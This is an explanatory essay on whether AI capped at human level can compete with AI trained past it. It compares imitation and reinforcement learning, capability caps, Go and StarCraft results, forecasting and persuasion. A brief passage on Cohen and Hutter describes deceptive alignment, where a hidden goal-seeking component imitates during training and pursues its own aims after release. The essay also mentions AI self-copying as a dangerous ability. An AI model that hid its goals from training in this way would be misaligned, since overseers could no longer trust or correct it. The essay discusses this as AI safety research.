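# Can AI capped at human level compete with AI trained past human performance?

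## What does it mean to cap an AI at human level?

A capability cap is a deliberate limit on how capable an AI system may become. The simplest cap is set at about the level of skilled humans, so the system may do what a good programmer, translator or analyst can do, but no more. People who favour caps fear that humans could not understand or control a system far more capable than themselves. The usual objection is that if one developer stops at human level and a rival does not, customers, investors and militaries may prefer the rival's system.

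### Imitation and reinforcement

Suppose a delivery company wants software to choose routes across a city and has years of recordings of its drivers. It could use imitation learning, which trains a program to copy human behaviour. Given a situation (the van's position, the hour, the next address), the program assigns a probability to each turn the driver might take. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the turn the driver actually took more probable. After millions of these adjustments, the program chooses routes much as the drivers do.

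The company could instead use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards results and needs no recordings. The program tries out routes, perhaps in a simulator, and training strengthens the choices that led to quick deliveries.

Imitation learning minimises the average of −log p(a | s), where s is the situation, a is the turn the human took, and p is the probability the program gave to that turn. This average is lowest when the program's probabilities match how often the drivers choose each turn in each situation. RL maximises the expected value of a reward, here perhaps the negative of the minutes taken, and its formula has no term for human choices.

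Researchers expect an AI trained to imitate people to stop improving near their level, because it is penalised for departing from what they did. A driving program that takes a shortcut no driver uses scores worse, because its turn differs from the recorded one. Under reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards faster trips, the same shortcut scores better. Driving in the bus lane also scores better if the company forgot to penalise it.

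Training an AI to imitate humans doesn't strictly cap it at human level. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that a model can become stronger than the targets it imitates if it manages to compress what they do. A program that has copied five hundred drivers also knows more streets than any one of them. Nobody has settled, either, whether the cap should be the level of the average driver, the best driver, or all the drivers at a depot pooling their knowledge.

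The large language models behind today's chatbots first learn by imitation, predicting text that people wrote. Their developers then train them further, partly with reinforcement learning (RL).

### Where the limit can go

A method cap restricts how developers train a system. It might permit imitation of people but forbid reinforcement learning on results. A performance cap restricts what the finished system can do, however it was trained, for instance by barring any system that beats professionals on an agreed set of tests. An input cap restricts the computing power or data used to build the system.

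A system can satisfy one of these caps and violate another. An imitator that learned only from the notebooks of Nobel laureates would satisfy a method cap and still outdo nearly everyone at science. A method cap would also forbid the many RL systems that are worse than people at their tasks. An input cap is easy to write down as a number, but algorithms improve, so a computing budget that produces a mediocre system one year may produce an expert a few years later. Only a performance cap limits ability directly, and it needs a test that people can trust.

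### Why stop near humans?

One reason to cap an AI at human level is that human ways of thinking are familiar. In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach to building systems that imitate human thought processes in a form their builders understand, and that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Developers ordinarily train one large network and find out afterwards what it can do. Users of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were still discovering its abilities long after its release. Conjecture calls computation that works without anybody knowing why "Magic", and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they use it. A designer who understands the parts can then put a reliable upper bound on what the whole system can do.

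Conjecture chose the human range for that bound because laws and institutions are already designed for actors with roughly human abilities. Its test of success is that replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations should not drastically change how the arrangement behaves. The company hoped to use the emulations to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, before anyone built something stronger. A reader of the proposal doubted the premise, arguing that people have not learned to build corporations, let alone AI companies, whose leaders reliably behave well.

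Conjecture admits that this is a slower path. It compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that embodied a great deal of human craftsmanship, with AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that taught itself by RL. AlphaZero is far stronger and in some sense simpler, which suggests that a system built to be understood may not keep up.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a different argument, based on motives, that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept everyone's death. An AI that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, which an advanced imitator should not be. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent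 as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They therefore advise regulators to restrict the spread of these long-term planners and spare imitators from burdensome rules, which is in effect a method cap.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six counterarguments, one of which, from the researcher David Krueger, bears directly on the ceiling. "Accomplish this" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish this as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might adopt the simpler rule and outperform the humans it imitates. They reply that the learner has to account for all its data, and that "act like a human, except in these few contexts, where you act optimally" is a cumbersome rule for doing so.

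Another worry is deceptive alignment. A goal-seeking component inside the network might imitate faithfully during training, so that training leaves it intact, and then pursue its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a component would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. That takes no intelligence, they argue, so training should tend to replace the component with something simpler. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

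Cohen and Hutter's opening argument has drawn sharper criticism than their rebuttals. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Matthew accepted their conclusion but rejected the argument for it. No human has taken over the world, he wrote, because no human was able to, and nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly could. He thinks imitators are probably safe because imitation is unlikely to give them enormous powers, but he considers it unsound to rely on their weakness in the long run. Another reader, Geoffrey, pointed out that some people do want mass death, and that somebody could train an imitator on them. Someone replied that such groups cannot afford to train the leading models.

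Matthew's objection matters a good deal for competition. If imitators are safe because they share human motives, a highly capable imitator would be safe too, and developers might give up little by using only imitation. But if imitators are safe because they are weak, that same weakness makes them less competitive.

### Limits that allow more than human ability

Some proposals to limit AI would still permit superhuman systems. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz suggests capping particular abilities and leaving others free. He aims for a "Goldilocks Zone" in which a system can deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence but lacks the combination of abilities that would let it cause a catastrophe. He gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system already in the zone.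 Builders might likewise give an AI laboratory assistant the skills to search for drugs and test them on tissue samples, but not the skills to persuade people or copy itself to other computers.

Mateusz acknowledges that in many fields the useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and he names medical research, self-driving cars and software for life-critical systems. He also rules out fields that combine large dangers with poor human understanding, such as the automation of AI safety research, which is close to the work Conjecture had in mind for its emulations.

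OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, is the most prominent of these. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman put forward two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its builders have aligned it perfectly.

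OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, the criteria should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

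OpenAI's proposal is not a cap at human level, because it leaves society to decide "how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence." Altman wrote on X the same day that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

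### A ceiling or a slower climb

Pacing differs from a cap in that it limits how fast AI systems improve, not how capable they may eventually become. Altman had endorsed pacing in September 2026, agreeing with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, that "we need to pace the frontier", meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

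Pacing and a fixed cap differ in how much a rival gains by ignoring them. A rival who ignores a six-week delay gains roughly six weeks, while one who ignores a fixed cap gains more every year for as long as its own systems keep improving. OpenAI's evolving limits are a mix of the two, because they set a ceiling that rises once safeguards meet the agreed standard. They work like pacing if developers meet that standard quickly, and like a cap if developers never meet it.

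Unlike pacing or OpenAI's scheme, a cap at human level would also require making today's frontier systems worse in several fields where they already exceed most people. Chess programs passed the best players decades ago, and no biochemist predicts protein shapes by eye as well as AlphaFold does. Landymore mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Whether or not that proof is correct, frontier systems do mathematics that most people cannot follow. But AI abilities are uneven. In early 2025 Mateusz noted that o1, an OpenAI model, answered doctoral-level questions yet could not play a perfect game of noughts and crosses. A cap applied to each skill separately would therefore remove a lot of ability in some fields and none in others.

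### Two tests of competitiveness

Hubinger's overview of 11 designs for safe advanced AI provides terms for discussing whether a limited system can compete. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged each design on four criteria. Two concern alignment: whether people would want a system to pursue the training objective, and whether the trained system actually pursues it. The other two concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the design without losing that lead. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach what the leader has today. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

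He included both tests because a safe proposal can still be useless. Doing nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it also does nothing about the risks that other developers create. Hubinger and his co-authors kept both tests, under slightly different names, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A design fails their performance test if other AI systems would easily outcompete it.

In imitative amplification, one of the 11 designs, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thought that imitating human language would probably be competitive to train for general decision-making and other mainly intellectual work, though not for fine motor control. He found the design's performance harder to judge, because it depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into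 easier pieces. If they can, enough assisted humans working together can solve the hard problems too, and so can a model that imitates them. But the design fails on any problem that needs a flash of insight no such group can produce. He also left open whether powerful systems need RL.

OpenAI's call for shared standards is partly a way to avoid having capped AI compete with uncapped AI. If every developer accepted the same cap, a capped system would only have to match other capped systems. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other developers held to comparable standards, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

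If rivals refuse to cap their systems, a capped system's chances depend on the gap in ability, on the returns to ability (how much more can be won, earned or discovered with each further step in skill), and on what can substitute for skill, such as speed or numbers. Suppose the delivery company's imitator plans routes that take five per cent longer than those of a competitor's RL program. If customers care only that a parcel arrives the same day, the company loses almost no business. If every contract goes to the fastest bidder, it could lose all its business, unless a few more vans can make up the time.

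## How much does training past human performance add?

Games give the clearest measurements of the gap between a system that copies people and one that learns to win, because every match has a result and a researcher can train one program both ways and have the two versions play each other. DeepMind has done this for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II.

### Reading a rating gap

Players of chess and Go express strength as an Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player wins and down when they lose. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

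expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player can expect 1/1.56, or 64 per cent of the points. For a gap of 400 the power of ten is 0.1 and the expected score is 91 per cent. For a gap of 800 it is 0.01, and the expected score is 99 per cent. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

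The first 400 points raise a player's score from 50 to 91 per cent, and the next 400 add only eight percentage points. Most of the benefit of extra skill therefore comes early when the opponent is fixed, but a player whose rival keeps improving has to keep gaining points just to hold the same score.

### Go: the same network, two teachers

In Go, two players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In each position, its network gives a probability to every move and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated lines of play, and it usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Training then brings the network's move probabilities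 closer to the search's results and its estimates closer to the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

To test learning from human games, the team trained a second network of identical design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. For the choice of move, both networks minimise −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the possible moves a, where p(a) is the probability the network gives to a move and π(a) is the target. For the human-trained network, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others, so the loss is −log p of that move, the same formula that trains the delivery company's imitator. For AlphaGo Zero, π comes from the search. The main difference between the two networks was therefore the source of their targets.

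The human-trained network was better at first, but the self-taught one, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero correctly predicted 49.0 per cent of moves in a set of professional games, against 54.3 per cent for the human-trained network. Ranking the two by how well they predicted human moves would therefore have put the weaker player first, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to define limits partly by perplexity. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured variants that nobody had known.

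Silver and colleagues plot the human-trained player's rating as a curve but do not give a number for the final gap. They do give ratings for several other versions of AlphaGo, from a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Used RL? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
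| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017 | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | Yes | 3,055 |

None of these programs learned only by imitating humans. The three older ones began with human games and then improved through RL. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is therefore weak evidence of how much a method cap reduces performance. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, and Silver and colleagues found that two changes to its design each added about 600 Elo points.

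AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network design and the same RL and search methods as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-built knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 87 per cent against Master. It won their match 89 to 11. Master still passed human level, so starting from human games does not limit a program to human level if RL follows.

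Search also adds a lot of strength. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network rates 2,130 Elo points below the full program, so most of the program's lead over people depends on looking ahead during the game. A method cap that covered only training would still let an imitator use search.

It is harder to say how far AlphaGo Zero is above the best humans. Programs that play mostly against each other get inflated ratings, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol to connect the ratings to human play. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol fits a gap of about 240 points between them, which would put him near 3,500 and AlphaGo Zero almost 1,700 points above him. Five games are too few to determine a rating precisely, but even if AlphaGo Zero's lead were half as large, he would win fewer than one game in a hundred.

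### StarCraft: from good amateur to grandmaster

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army in real time and can see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the game. AlphaStar first learned to predict each action in a collection of human replays. DeepMind then trained it for 44 days with reinforcement learning, in a league of programs that played one another to expose weaknesses. A limit on AlphaStar's actions per minute kept it from winning through inhuman speed.

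DeepMind entered two versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, on the game's official online service, Battle.net, under anonymous accounts. The version trained only to imitate human players had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. The final version was rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Battle.net uses its own rating scale, so the Elo formula may not accurately convert these rating gaps into win rates.

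Reinforcement learning took AlphaStar from the level of a good amateur to that of a top human player, but not clearly beyond. A cap on performance at the level of the best human players might have permitted the final AlphaStar, while a cap on training methods that allowed only imitation would have left it better than only 84 per cent of human players.

The final version also relied partly on imitation. Its RL stage began from the imitation-trained network, and DeepMind penalised it whenever its choices drifted from that network's. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration would almost never discover a strategy that needs thousands of correct steps. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it would drop them before it learned to use them. Training on human replays kept the program using such strategies. Learning Go did not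 require human data, so how much a developer loses by giving up RL, or by giving up human data, varies by task.

Both games also reward beating an opponent. In games where people are the AI's partners, playing unlike a human may cost points.

### Language models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Much of the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests.

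*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares a model before and after RL training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with RL to produce correct answers, skipping the usual step of imitating worked examples. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with one attempt per problem.

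Researchers disagree about what the RL added. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, varied how many attempts models got at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the RL in such experiments had been too short. After much longer training, their model solved problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

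If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer under a method cap could recover much of the loss by letting its imitator try many times and keeping the answers that pass a check. That would work for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked quickly, but it would not help much with a legal strategy, where nobody can tell quickly which of a hundred drafts is best. If the Nvidia result holds more widely, extra attempts would not be enough even in mathematics.

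### Copying a skill and copying the ability to learn

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A newly hired programmer, for example, may know little about a company's code in January and a great deal by June. Most current AI systems lack this ability, and a language model ordinarily retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

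Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that because of this, pure imitation gives up a lot of capability. He thinks imitation can capture what a person can do at a given moment, but not how that person works out something new over weeks or months. He made the argument to a researcher whose safety plan, like Cohen and Hutter's advice to regulators, relied on imitators being safe.

Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose AlphaZero trains only until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and another network studies every stage of its progress from 0 to 2500. Byrnes is confident that this second network could not continue to 3500 by itself, with no games against itself and no further changes to its parameters. A player rated 3500 would score 99.7 per cent against one rated 2500. He thinks a person's progress from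 confusion to expertise is the same kind of process as AlphaZero's learning.

His opponent agreed that the network would fail under those conditions, but expected future imitation methods to succeed if they had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. He argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. Another participant suggested that a language model might do this by writing out a couple of hundred board positions, estimating the value of each, correcting the estimates by looking two moves ahead, and training on the corrections.

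Byrnes accepted the sketch but pointed out that the model would then be improving through its own play rather than by imitation, so the argument that imitators are safe would not cover what it learned that way. For example, a Pac-Man program that copies players who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it were then trained with RL on the game's score. His opponent answered that imitation could remain the only training objective, because the model would be imitating a person who learns, but he conceded that current methods cannot do this and that his plan would have some drawbacks.

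Neither position makes it easy to keep a useful system at human level. If Byrnes is right, a developer must choose between an imitator that stops learning and a system that is no longer a pure imitator. If his opponent is right, a pure imitator could keep learning for longer than any human life. It would satisfy a method cap but might exceed any performance cap set at human level. His opponent acknowledged that nobody knows what a faithful copy of a person would do after a thousand years, since no person has lived that long.

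In March 2026, Byrnes extended the argument to language models in a post called *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines training a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A human student's brain would change as she read, but the model's parameters stay fixed, so for each new word it must make sense of the books from scratch, in one pass through a limited number of layers. Byrnes thinks one pass has too few steps to build up a whole chain of ideas in which each depends on earlier ones, as eigenvectors depend on matrices.

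A commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself, which carry the result of one full pass into the start of the next. The total number of steps then has no fixed limit, and RL could reward notes that the model can use easily. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook pages, which the model would still have to understand in a single pass. The commenter conceded that learning through notes might be very inefficient, but thought that automating AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra.

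Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Byrnes cites the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on pretraining data, and mathematicians' observation that models do not come up with useful new concepts. That observation predates the claimed solution of the Riemann hypothesis, though a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

The disadvantage that Byrnes's argument implies for a capped developer has not yet fully appeared, because RL-trained language models also keep their parameters fixed once in use and so can't learn on the job either. For now, the gap between an imitator and its RL-trained rivals is mainly what RL adds. If a rival solves continual learning by some method other than imitation, its systems will keep improving as customers use them, and a fixed imitator will fall further behind the longer it stays in service.

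### Imitators that beat their teachers

Adding a second objective to imitation can take a system past the people or programs it learned from. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, trained an imitator with bonuses for exploring. Roughly, it minimises

(expert's score − learner's score) − λ × curiosity reward

where the scores come from whichever scoring rule, within an allowed set, makes the learner look worst beside the expert. The curiosity reward is larger where events differ from what the demonstrations would lead the system to expect, and λ sets how much that counts. If λ is zero, the best possible result is a perfect copy of the expert. Above zero, the best strategy differs from the expert's. The system did better than its demonstrators on Atari video games and simulated robot-control tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity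 of this kind may lead a system to pursue an objective "not implied by the demonstrations."

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds RL to imitation so that a program can improve on a flawed expert. The program learns from recordings that show what happened but not which actions the expert took, and it works out the missing actions by experiment. It follows the expert while that helps and relies on its own experience once it estimates that it can do better. The largest reported gain, scores up to 130 per cent higher, is over a standard RL program, so it shows how much imitation helps RL but not how far the program surpassed the expert.

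A cap that permits only imitation would rule out both systems, because each has an incentive to depart from what it was shown, but a cap on performance might allow either one. A system can beat its demonstrator without beating people in general, since the demonstrator may be mediocre or another program. If the delivery company copied its worst drivers and added a reward for exploring, the resulting system might beat them all and still lose to the company's best driver.

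Mixed systems like these make a method cap hard to specify. The rule would have to limit how much weight a system may put on anything other than imitation, by setting a value for λ or for AlphaStar's penalty. No such value corresponds to human level, because the same value might leave one system below its teachers and let another far surpass them, depending on the task and the length of training.

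## In which domains does superhuman ability pay most?

AlphaGo Zero's lead over professional players decides every game of Go because the result depends only on choosing better moves. Most work depends on other things too, so an equally large lead may help very little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes this using the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so the marginal return to hiring another pilot is low when there are no spare planes. Amodei proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much extra ability helps with a particular task and over what period.

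How much superhuman ability helps depends largely on four features of a domain: how much room there is to outperform the best humans, whether rivals compete head to head, how quickly and easily people can check results, and whether something other than ability is the main limit.

### The four features

Superhuman ability helps only where the best humans fall short of what is possible. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player gains nothing. Chess has much more room for improvement. When a program first beat the world champion, in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the best humans ahead again, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Programs have since become strong enough to give up about 2.4 pawns. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks that intelligence in general has an upper bound. He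 compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", where each improvement to an almost perfect ball is smaller than the last. He grants that clever individuals have not yet reached the bound.

When rivals compete directly, a small advantage can win the whole prize. A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent loses many individual games but almost always wins a hundred-game match. Lawsuits, auctions and air combat are similar. A small advantage matters less when rivals don't compete directly. For example, a delivery company with slightly worse routes than one serving a different town may stay in business for decades.

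Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a score, so developers can most easily push a system past human level where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Customers in those domains can also see the difference and pay for it. But quick checking also lets a capped AI trained to imitate people narrow the gap somewhat through repeated attempts.

Amodei's essay lists five things that can hold back even a very capable AI. Processes in the outside world take time, as when cells need days to grow. Data may be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few collisions to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws and people's habits restrict what anyone may do, and physics limits what is possible. Amodei expects AI to get around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing a test-tube experiment that replaces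 a slow animal study. In a domain with a severe bottleneck, a cap may therefore be a small disadvantage at first and a larger one once a rival has found a way past the bottleneck.

### Long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra ability helps far less in long-range strategy than in engineering. They call designing a bridge or winning a chess game a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its merits, and raising a company's value over the next decade a long-term goal. Chance matters more the further ahead a planner looks, until even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for example, large computer models easily beat simple methods over a few days, but their advantage then shrinks.

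Barak and Edelman use data from the tests that Swedish men take on entering the army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman treat these scores as a rough human counterpart of AI's main strength, which they expect to be processing large amounts of information quickly. They say that if this skill were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

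They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage, if any, so they doubt that an organisation whose AI systems all had short-term goals would suffer "a severe competitive disadvantage". Unlike a cap at human level, their restriction limits how far ahead an AI plans, and the AI engineers in their example may be far better than any human engineer. The argument suggests that a firm could cap its AI's strategic ability with little competitive loss, but not its engineering ability.

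The Swedish scores are weak evidence for this. They compare people within the ordinary human range, so they don't show how a strategist far outside it would do, and boards choose executives for their contacts, ambition and luck as well as their intelligence. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that companies might do better with smarter chief executives, but they find it implausible that boards paying such high salaries would have overlooked this. One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one strategy that people cannot match, so sceptics must show that none exists. Another rejected the division between short and long horizons, arguing that mathematicians also make long plans and that many executives think mainly about the next quarter. His example was Hamilton, who sketched a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, well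 before Perelman completed the proof.

Barak and Edelman also give a technical reason to expect AI to be weaker at long plans. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 2 per cent chance of a dead end, it finishes a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time and a 500-step task about once in 25,000 tries. RL therefore has almost nothing to learn from in the longer task. When they wrote, RL had succeeded mostly in games. It has since worked on mathematics and code, but results such as DeepSeek's came from problems that a computer can mark as soon as the model answers, which fits their view that short-term domains benefit most.

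### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask where people already perform close to the limit. In slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three obstacles to better performance: computation in chess, limits intrinsic to the task in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. Machines have abundant computation, but most tasks, he says, are not like chess. In their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

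A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, argued in support that people work out what is blocking their goals and adjust, which makes them harder to predict or steer. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Forecasting tournaments test half of the prediction directly. Researchers commonly grade forecasters with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who gives 80 per cent to something that then happens scores 0.04 for that forecast.

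ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, a gap equal to roughly a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up around November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top systems' results fitted parity better than a lead for either side.

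Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because the AI systems and the original superforecasters answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust the scores statistically to compare them. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

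The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. Its first tournament of 2026 had 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. The professionals won, though their lead had nearly disappeared. They have beaten the bots in every such comparison so far, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Humans also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in the last edition to finish before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI came third.

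Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has barely held so far. They will have been right about the limit if AI progress stops near its current level, but AI will pass that limit if it keeps improving at the past year's pace.

Daniel Reeves argues for a low limit on forecasting skill. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports data, so there is clearly more to know about geopolitics than about football results.

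Astral Codex Ten then estimates how much forecasting could still improve, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Based on three comparisons with past advances, including the rise of chess programs, the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85. If a market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event happened, these three AIs would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. The author calls the arithmetic rough and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent.

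The value of a four-point edge in forecasting a probability depends on who is competing. A government deciding whether to prepare for a war would probably do the same at 50 per cent as at 54. A trader who pays 50 pence for a contract that has a 54 per cent chance of paying £1 expects to make 8 per cent on the stake, and can repeat the bet. But everyone else can use the market price as a free forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price and found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, beat that price by more than luck could explain. A developer whose AI is capped at human level could match nearly all of them on those questions by copying the price.

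### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that superhuman ability would help much with persuasion, arguing that a large advantage in intelligence does not help anyone talk a dog out of its bone. The best experiments suggest otherwise, at least for text conversations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run largely by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In three of the experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

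| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth or so of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best human debaters could win £1,000, chose the topics themselves and had three weeks to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was larger than the AI's.

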